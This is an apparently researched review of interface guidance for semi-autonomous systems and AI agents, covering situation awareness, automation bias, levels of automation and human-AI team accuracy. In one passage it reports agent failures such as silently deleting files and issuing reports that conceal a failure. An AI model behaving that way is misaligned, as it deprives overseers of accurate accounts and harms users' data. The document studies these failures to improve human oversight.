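# Design guidelines for interactive machine learning and autonomous systems: user control, transparency and explanation

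## What these systems are and why their interfaces need special guidance

A semi-autonomous system does part of a task by itself while a person supervises, approves or takes over. Design guidelines for these systems cover what the machine may decide, what it displays, how it explains its output, and how the person corrects or stops it. Many of the oldest guidelines come from aviation, where autopilots have done part of the flying since the 1930s. Newer guidelines cover interactive machine learning, in which a user repeatedly inspects a model's output, gives feedback and sees the model change. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the running system, such as an airline captain or someone clearing an inbox.

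Most advice on interface design assumes a program that responds in the same way every time. Three examples show where that assumption fails.

### An email sorter, a car and an office agent

A hypothetical email sorter files incoming messages into folders. When the user moves a misfiled invoice out of the newsletter folder, the sorter's model trains on the correction and files later messages differently. This arrangement is common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces one meaning of "human in the loop" to machine learning practice, where people's interactions with a system are used to train it further.

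Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, changes lanes and handles junctions while the driver watches. It is Level 2 on the automation scale of SAE, an engineering society, which means that it automates part of the driving and the driver must stay attentive and intervene when necessary. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, describes a car with the system as "not self-driving". RDW provisionally approved the system on 10 April 2026, according to its Finnish counterpart Traficom (2026). In the Dutch version, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that they are watching the road and that their hands could take over. A driver who keeps looking away gets warnings and eventually a temporary lockout. RDW also cautions that American and European cars run different software, so American incidents do not apply directly to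 Europe.

An AI agent for office work is a language model with access to tools such as a calendar, a mailbox and a browser. It takes a series of steps towards a goal the user has set. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists travel booking, document drafting and messages to stakeholders as tasks that agents could already take over completely. The user may see only occasional requests for approval and then the finished result.

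### How they differ from ordinary software

A message sorter that misfiles one message in fifty may be working exactly as its developers built it, because its output is an estimate, whereas a spreadsheet that adds wrongly has a bug. Wrong outputs are more dangerous in a car. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into 58 reported incidents, 14 of them crashes. The most common reports describe cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Most reports came from owners' complaints, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens. Agents make errors that are harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues list silent deletion of files, tool calls with the wrong parameters and reports that conceal a failure.

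The systems' behaviour also changes after purchase. The sorter is designed to change with every correction, and the car changes through software updates. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone from mid-2021, and sent cars an update meant to detect when glare or dust had degraded the cameras' view. Tesla began revising that detector in June 2024, after a fatal crash, and its own analysis was that the revision might have affected three of the nine incidents under investigation. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when the revision had gone out or which cars had it, and an individual driver is probably no better informed.

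NHTSA and RDW both hold the driver responsible at all times, but a Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, another of the company's driver assistance systems, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The plaintiffs mainly argued that the design was at fault because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was meant for and did not check drivers' attention adequately. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and an appeal was expected, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge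 Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). One verdict settles little law, but this one shows that "the driver was supposed to be watching" may not be a complete defence for a company whose interface made it easy not to watch.

The split is less visible with the office agent, because one person has both roles. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user is trying to get a job done while also being expected to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and wise.

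### The vocabulary of supervision

Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined these three levels, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) builds on her definition. A driver approaching a junction in the supervised car sees the red light and the speedometer (level one), realises that the car is not slowing as it should (level two) and foresees that it will enter the junction in about two seconds (level three). A driver can reach the first two levels without reaching the third. Some owners who reported red-light incidents to NHTSA complained that the car had given no warning of what it was about to do, so they had to predict this from its motion.

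A mental model is a person's lasting internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what the system will do. Someone who believes that an email sorter goes by sender will correct one message from the bank and expect all the bank's mail to follow. If the sorter actually goes by the words in each message, the next statement may land in the wrong folder again, and the user will conclude that corrections do nothing. The same kind of mismatch can be fatal in a cockpit. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes an airliner whose pilots, on the approach to Nagoya, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing, in which the aircraft trims itself to climb. Believing they had switched it off, they pushed the nose down, but the aircraft kept pitching up until it stalled and crashed.

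An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow the task closely enough to notice a failure or take over. Someone who asks the office agent to book a week of travel and comes back an hour later sees a tidy itinerary, but not the rejected options, the guess about the budget or the hotel search that failed halfway. People commonly leave agents to work unattended. For example, one regular user of AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

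Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the current situation. Glare degrades the car's cameras, so a driver with calibrated trust watches the road more closely when the sun is low. The driver needs the car's help to do this well, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed for its visibility investigation, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Trust can also be too low. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warned in 2003 that users with high trust can miss errors, and that users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to develop it in the first place.

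Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion even against other evidence. A manager who signs a contract that the office agent drafted with last year's price is overrelying on the agent. If the manager had the right price on the desk but assumed the agent had found a newer one, automation bias is the likely reason.

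Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people miss defects in a coding agent's work. Their 36 participants each completed six small Python tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, though the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so confidence barely indicated whether the solution was right. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they missed.

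These errors were planted in short laboratory exercises, so the exact miss rate will not apply to other work. But a travel plan or a contract usually comes with no automatic checks, and its errors are probably no easier to find.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups were small, with six and seven people. But if people need to be good at a task to supervise it, then the effect of automation on that skill matters a great deal.

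### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined that problem in chemical plants and similar industries, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate partly because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The two main tasks are to watch that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not.

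Operators who take over from automation need skills they no longer practice. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may be a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, and operators who have never run the plant by hand may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

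Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who takes over from a failing machine doesn't get that time to prepare, and needs more skill than average because something unusual has generally gone wrong by then.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy figures without taking them in. Her most serious objection is that if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check in real time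 that the decisions are correct.

More reliable automation therefore makes the operator's job harder. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so a plant that almost never fails may need the greatest investment in training. Endsley later called a similar pattern the automation conundrum. Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control.

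Her paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Later evidence supports her claim about manual skill. *Flying the Needles*, a study of airline pilots cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found that flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. The case is less settled for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues apply the ironies to them directly and collect studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but this is a position paper, and agents are too new for anyone to have followed their supervisors over a career. The mechanism is easy to picture, though. After an agent has drafted every contract for three years, a manager who no longer drafts any still has to notice an odd clause.

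### Where the guidance comes from

Human factors research studies how people work with machines and aims to make their supervision of those machines safe. Its early rules for automation came from work on aircraft cockpits. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) offered tentative guidelines, and *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) gave the fullest early statement, calling for automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators". Billings held that the human must be in command, and must therefore be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the human, and each should have information about the other's intentions. The FAA's 2003 chapter on automation turned much of this into requirements. A system should keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, report its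 own failures, not interfere with manual work, and let users override it unless they would have no time to decide.

Billings wrote for trained crews and for machines whose normal behaviour a pilot could learn. The email sorter's user, however, has had no training, and the sorter's behaviour shifts with each correction, so it can be only partly predictable in his sense. Its mistakes are also easy to undo. Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software, therefore focuses instead on whether ordinary users can understand the program, change what it has learned and recover from its errors.

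Legal rules focus on affected persons, the people about whom a system's output helps to decide. If the office agent sorts job applications and the manager interviews only those at the top, the applicants are affected persons. They may never see the agent's interface, and they need protection even if the agent suits the manager well. One legal tool is to require a competent human overseer, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers are expected to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs and override them where necessary. Early evidence on whether people can do this was discouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies require,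 and that the requirement can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

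## Endsley's advice that tools inform decisions and do not make them

If people are poor at catching a machine's mistakes, designers can change what people have to check. Mica Endsley recommends that a tool help operators understand the situation and leave the decision to them. An office agent that followed this advice when booking a manager's trip would list the flights and fares, point out any clash with a meeting, and let the manager choose.

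### The recommendation and the guidelines around it

The automation chapter of Endsley and Jones's handbook *Designing for Situation Awareness* (3rd ed., 2025) sets out the design principle that tools should support the operator's situation awareness instead of supplying decisions. The principle responds to a problem the book calls the decision support dilemma. A tool that recommends an action can improve people's decisions when it is right, but when it is wrong, they may do worse than they would have done alone.

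Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) set out a wider group of guidelines based on several decades of automation research. *On the Road to Autonomy, Remember the Operator* (2016), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists the main ones. Designers should automate only where necessary, because people who have something to do stay engaged. A system should be simple, consistent and suited to the user's goals, so that the user can form an accurate mental model of it. It should combine related information so that the operator doesn't have to piece it together. It should also make every change of mode very obvious, which the pilots in the Nagoya crash needed.

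In her 2018 talk *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley summarized the operator's needs as knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. She added that a general opinion of a system's reliability is not enough to base trust on. The operator also has to know whether the system is getting good data and is operating within the conditions its designers planned for.

### Four stages of a task

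In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four parts that a machine can take over: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do and doing it. Under ergonomics guidance from 2022, hosted by the charity Patient Safety Learning, designers should be clear about which of the four parts the machine can perform for each task, and when it may do so without human oversight.

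Suppose the office agent handles job applications by collecting the CVs, working out that one applicant lacks a required licence, ranking the candidates and emailing the rejections. Under Endsley's advice, the agent may still do the first two steps, but the manager should rank the candidates and decide whom to reject. The agent may then send the emails.

The National Academies' version of this advice depends on how much the AI does. They expect AI that improves people's understanding of events to be the most useful and the least likely to put them out of the loop. AI that helps with decisions may be useful if people can easily see the basis for its recommendation, a test similar to the one in US rules on clinical decision support. AI that handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, carries the greatest risk. The Academies accept that some jobs, such as defence against cyberattacks,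 leave no time for a person to act.

The line between informing a decision and making it is not sharp, because a tool can influence a choice without recommending anything. The National Academies cite experiments by Yeh and Wickens in which automation highlighted possible targets in a scene. People were more likely to choose a highlighted target even when it was the wrong one, and more likely to miss targets that were not highlighted. A red flag beside an applicant's name may have the same effect, even though the agent has only interpreted a CV.

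The choosing stage can also be automated to different degrees. The best-known scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. By level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. An agent that drafts a contract and waits for approval is at about level 5, which is much more automation than Endsley would advise.

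One of Endsley's own experiments complicates this advice. *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared different ways of dividing a simulated control task between person and computer. People had higher situation awareness and less work when the computer selected the option, though overall performance improved only slightly. In normal operation, they benefited most from automating the last stage, carrying out the action, but they then recovered worse when the automation failed. This suggests that people may still recover poorly from failures if a designer leaves them the choice but automates everything else.

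### Why a recommendation weakens the check

Endsley argues that a person's judgement is no longer independent once they have seen a system's recommendation. This is an objection to designers, who often justify a recommendation by saying that a person will check it. People anchor on the recommendation, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. They then look for information about that one answer and tend to find reasons to agree.

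A person catches more of a tool's errors when they judge each case independently. Suppose a tool and a person each get 90 of 100 cases right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). In 18 other cases exactly one of them is wrong, so their answers differ and somebody can look again. If the person instead sees the tool's answer first and goes along with half of its ten errors, five wrong answers pass unnoticed instead of one.

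Engineers call the independent arrangement parallel. The National Academies conclude that people and AI work in series instead, a point they take from an earlier edition of Endsley and Jones. In a strict series both parts have to work, so the pair above would get only 81 cases right (0.9 × 0.9), fewer than either would alone. This model is generally too pessimistic, since people do catch some errors, but the Academies cite cases where the pair did no better than its parts. Image analysts using an automatic target recogniser rarely did better than both the recogniser alone and the analysts alone. Air traffic controllers did better without an imperfect conflict detector than with it.

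In 1994, Layton, Smith and McCoy tested three versions of a flight-planning tool by having participants reroute airliners around bad weather. One version let participants sketch routes and see the consequences, another searched for routes within limits the participants set, and a third also proposed a route unprompted. When the proposed route was poor, participants who had received it were more likely to choose it than those who had not.

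Sarter and Schroeder came closest to testing Endsley's advice directly, in a 2001 study of ice on aircraft. They had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches, in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that told the pilot how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid, particularly with commands and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid could be assumed to be perfectly reliable. The sample was small, and although informing pilots was safer than instructing them, it still made their performance worse when the information was wrong.

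Drawing on these two studies and one by Olson and Sarter, the National Academies report that people are 30–60% more likely to err when an AI system is wrong than when it gives no advice. They don't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases, so the size of the effect is less well established than its direction. For someone who errs in 10% of cases unaided, a relative increase would give an error rate of 13–16%, while an increase in percentage points would give 40–70%.

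The way a tool presents its advice also affects the result. In a 2021 experiment that the Academies describe, Friesen and colleagues tested displays for planning a helicopter's path. When the system generated one specific path, pilots tended to follow it even if another would have saved fuel and time. When the display showed the constraints and several possible paths, they more often picked the best route. The second display is close to what Endsley recommends, because the machine does a great deal of calculation and the pilot still chooses. Showing how confident the system was in its recommendations helped less. In a 1994 test of decision aids for fighter pilots, Endsley and Kiris tried showing confidence as percentages, bars, rankings and categories such as "high" and "low". The advice did not significantly improve performance, even for novices, and most of the formats slowed decisions.

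Several authoritative documents repeat the anchoring argument, but they are not independent of one another. National Academies biographies list Endsley as chair of the committee behind the National Academies report. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement, *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, uses almost the same words as Endsley, a past president of the society. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from the experiments, most of which other researchers ran.

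### From passive monitoring to the automation conundrum

When a machine makes the decisions, the operator also becomes a spectator. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examined how this affects situation awareness. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The study varied the system's share of the decision over five levels, from no help to full automation. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide alone.

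People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had absorbed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Similarly, a manager who reads a finished itinerary may remember the departure time but not notice that the connection is too short.

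Leaving a person even a small role in an automated task can help. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots tracked, monitored and targeted at the same time. Under full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot kept the final decision to release. Pilots with that decision responded faster on the separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation, although they had more to do. Tracking was worst when pilots did everything by hand, so automating the targeting also helped.

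Endsley generalised from such results to the automation conundrum, which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. By "more automation" she means automating more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels or over longer sequences of tasks. An office agent that runs for an hour on a single instruction is more automated in all four ways. The National Academies call such an instruction goal-based control and warn that these systems queue up more tasks, so people may be less likely to see when they need to step in.

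This happens partly because people use automation to free themselves for other work, which draws their attention away from the automation. The Academies found that intermediate levels of automation, where person and machine share the task, improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome the problem.

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to test for a general trade-off. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which combines stage and level, and calculated how the outcomes changed with rank. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

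The meta-analysis found that harm was most likely when automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. Endsley's advice sets the limit for tools at the same point, and this finding is the best quantitative support for it. However, the meta-analysis relies heavily on studies of students doing laboratory tasks.

### The dispute over realistic work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find this trade-off when they studied automation in simulators of industrial control rooms. In *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design*, they noted that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. One of those four tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise.

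They compared the results of these four studies with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator. They measured how each outcome changed with automation using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1, when an outcome always falls as automation rises, to +1, when it always rises. Most of the values across the five studies were zero. In the nuclear experiment, automation of the operating procedures was unrelated to routine performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with each step of automation, the opposite of what the conundrum predicts, and the effect was large.

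Their comparison includes little evidence on the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens after a failure. Only one of the five studies, the one with air traffic controllers, has an entry for performance after a return to manual control, and that entry is zero. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised a similar objection in a 2020 reply to a later paper by the pair, arguing that finding no effect from the degree of automation was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the rise in situation awareness. It also leaves the lumberjack effect with little direct support among professionals in complex work.

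Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that levels of automation are of little use to designers. They quote a 2013 report to the FAA, which found that several airlines had first adopted policies based on fixed levels and then dropped them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in ways that don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

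David Kaber and Endsley defended the levels in 2018, in the journal that published the criticism. The National Academies summarise their case as being that a scale of levels gives "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and lets researchers compare designs systematically. The level can change during use, because person and machine can exchange tasks as conditions change. Designers also have to divide the tasks between person and machine, whether or not they call the result a level.

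The two sides are partly discussing different uses of the scale, which can describe a design well and still predict poorly how a nuclear crew will perform with it. Endsley's advice depends only on the distinction between informing and choosing, so it could still apply without the ten levels. But control room designers should test the predicted loss of awareness with real operators, because the one experiment here that did so found a gain in awareness.

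### The five ironies of AI

Endsley extended the argument to machine learning in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written forty years after Bainbridge's paper. The first of her five ironies is that AI is "still not that intelligent". The other four concern what happens to people as AI gets better.

The more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the harder it is for people to understand. Older automation followed rules that an engineer could write down, but a learned model has no such rules to inspect. Users have to build a mental model of it from experience, and the system may change before they have finished, as the email sorter can each time its user corrects it.

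More capable AI also weakens people's ability to compensate for its failings. Operators who know they have lost track of a situation normally slow down and look for more information, but people are bad at recognizing when this has happened. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a 2023 study of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% overreliance. Both could be true, because a driver who is free to look around may see more at some moments and much less at others, but will find it hard to tell these moments apart.

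Her next irony is that the more intelligent a system is, the harder its limits and biases are to see, so people cannot judge when to use it. Even developers may not know what a model has learned from unrepresentative data, and users usually know less. A recruiter who is supposed to correct for bias in an applicant ranking cannot see that bias in any single case and has already anchored on the ranking.

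The last irony concerns natural language. People judge information by its source, its age, and any gaps or contradictions in it. A chatbot removes those cues by blending many sources into one confidently worded answer. Endsley cites an early 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics associated with known misinformation. The test used an old model, and she expected filters to improve. Her point about missing cues applies equally to a much more accurate model, because its rare errors are written as fluently as its correct answers.

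Several of her remedies go beyond the 2017 guidelines. She wants developers to label AI output and its sources, and to avoid the words "intelligent" and "autonomous", which encourage unrealistic expectations. She also wants them to document what a model's training does not cover. People need refresher training when the system changes, and each new version needs testing with its users before release. For fast decisions, she prefers real-time display transparency to explanations, which a busy operator has no time to study.

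### What survives if the AI is intelligent

Endsley's first irony, that AI is "still not that intelligent", is wrong as a general statement about AI in late 2026. In 2023 she described ChatGPT as able only to rephrase the information in its database and predict likely next words. She defined an intelligent system as one that recognises situations, adapts to changes and solves even novel problems, and argued that generative AI was only an excellent mimic. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which had no existing solutions to rephrase, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

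Some of the narrower claims under that heading have held up better. Endsley wrote that systems that rely on cameras and other sensors have trouble with noisy data, and that AI needs to recognise situations it cannot handle. The Tesla crashes in NHTSA's visibility investigation fit both points.

*Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* uses the premise to argue that AI will not take over tasks completely, and that design should therefore centre on human decisions. Without the premise, a tool's accuracy can be a reason to reject Endsley's advice. Suppose the tool now errs in one case out of 100, and the person, given good information but no recommendation, errs in ten out of 100. Withholding the recommendation to protect the person's independence would then lead to nine more errors per 100 cases than if the person accepted every recommendation.

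The anchoring argument applies however capable the machine is. Someone who reads a recommendation before forming a view can no longer form an independent one, whether the recommendation is good or bad. This matters less often with an excellent tool, but when the tool is wrong, there may be nobody to notice. The conundrum also applies to capable AI, since it holds that the problem grows as systems become more reliable. The ironies about understanding, hidden limits and fluent language, if they hold, also get worse as AI becomes more capable.

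The range of jobs the advice fits does change. It fits best where the person is there to catch errors, or where the decision depends on something other than accuracy. A manager choosing between two qualified applicants is also deciding what kind of team to build, and a tool's better record at predicting job performance would not settle that. The advice fits worst where the tool is much more accurate than the person and the person does nothing but sign off on its output.

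In those cases, something other than the person's judgement has to provide the protection. HFES recommends that a system be certified before it operates independently in a safety-critical role, based on test data showing that it is at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people. If the design relies on a human backup, tests should show that operators can notice a failure and take over in time, even when distracted and less vigilant. HFES would also make developers liable for the system's performance, because users often cannot tell when it has reached its limits.

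## Ways of giving advice, and how people and AI perform together

A person who checks a tool's answers can make the final answers more accurate by correcting mistakes, or less accurate by rejecting answers that were right. Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the tool already is.

### How good the person's check has to be

Suppose a tool is right with probability *a*. The person overturns a share *u* of its correct answers and repairs a share *c* of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is then:

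*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The person leaves *a*(1 − *u*) of the answers correct and repairs another (1 − *a*)*c*. They improve on the tool only if they repair more answers than they spoil, which means (1 − *a*)*c* > *au*, or equivalently *c*/*u* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

That threshold is 2.3 for a tool that is right 70% of the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Suppose the office agent recommends paying or holding each invoice, and the manager fixes half of its wrong recommendations but overturns 5% of its correct ones. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the manager raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the same manager lowers accuracy to about 94.5%.

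This calculation counts all errors equally, which is often unrealistic. If repairing a mistake saves 20 times as much as spoiling an answer costs, the threshold at 99% falls from 99 to about 5. A check on payments may then be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors.

### What happens on average

In experiments, people and AI together usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better at the task than the people are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance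 when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54), but the combination beat both when people were better alone (g = 0.46).

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the finding that advanced programmers caught far more of a coding agent's defects than beginners did.

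Results varied widely around this average. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from fixed options, but did significantly better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The loss also seemed to be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect.

Newer evidence suggests that the loss persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reported on 420 papers about generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The benchmark is also slightly too high,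 because whichever did better in each experiment did so partly by luck. But a loss in two nearly separate sets of studies is hard to dismiss, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect it to shrink as AI improves.

Professionals can have the same difficulty. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. A panel of five specialists set the standard for a correct reading. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its estimates did not improve their readings on average. The estimates improved readings when the AI was confident and made them less accurate when it was uncertain.

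The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. A radiologist who notices a shadow and then learns that the AI rates disease as likely may count the same shadow twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats this kind of overlap as central to whether the person, the AI or the assisted person should decide. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise shows that accuracy alone does not guarantee that a person and a model will do better together, because the gain also depends on how far their errors coincide. On real forecasting tasks, current models did not naturally meet the conditions for a gain, and prompts meant to make their errors differ from people's helped little.

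### Five ways to present advice

A designer can try to get people to correct more mistakes, change fewer right answers, or review only the cases where they are likely to help. The table shows how five designs would work for the manager with the invoices.

| Design | What the manager sees | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation at once | "Hold this invoice", before reading it | Missing something the agent has found |
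| Recommendation after an answer | The invoice alone, then the agent's view once the manager has chosen | Anchoring on a wrong recommendation |
| Evidence for and against | "The amount matches the order" and "the bank account is new", with no recommendation | Settling on one answer and ignoring what speaks against it |
| Sorting by risk | A pile of low-risk invoices for one reader and a pile of high-risk ones for two | Spending attention on the wrong cases |
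| Flagging likely errors | Nothing, unless the manager's own decision looks mistaken | Slips and oversights |

An immediate recommendation is the quickest to use and the usual baseline in experiments. It is also the design most exposed to anchoring.

### Advice after the person has answered

Researchers often have participants answer first, then show them advice and let them answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor system and uses it to measure how much advice changes people's minds. When used for real work, this procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think.

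*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on their group, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

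When the AI was wrong, participants who were immediately shown its suggestion found the right ingredient in 8% of cases, compared with 27% for those using the forcing designs and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore reduced overreliance, but people using it still did far worse on these questions than participants with no AI.

Overall accuracy was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing, against 42% with no AI. The formula helps explain why forcing gained so little. Working back from these averages, forcing raised the share of mistakes that people repaired from 8% to 27%, but it also raised the share of correct suggestions that they overturned from about 28% to 33%. The second increase could be chance, but because three-quarters of the suggestions were correct, even a small increase cancels most of the benefit. When a tool is right 75% of the time, the share of mistakes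 repaired must be three times the share of correct suggestions overturned just to match the accuracy of copying the AI. In both groups it was the smaller of the two shares, so people would have found the ingredient more often by copying the AI.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore probably drop the design that best protects users from wrong advice. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

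In urgent work, advice may come late whether or not the designer intended it to. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested support for time-critical medical decisions. Eighteen participants said that they considered the system's recommendations, but that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that cognitive forcing only postpones the recommendation, and that if the person disagrees with it, the tool still gives no help with the other options. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to examine and leaves the choice to them.

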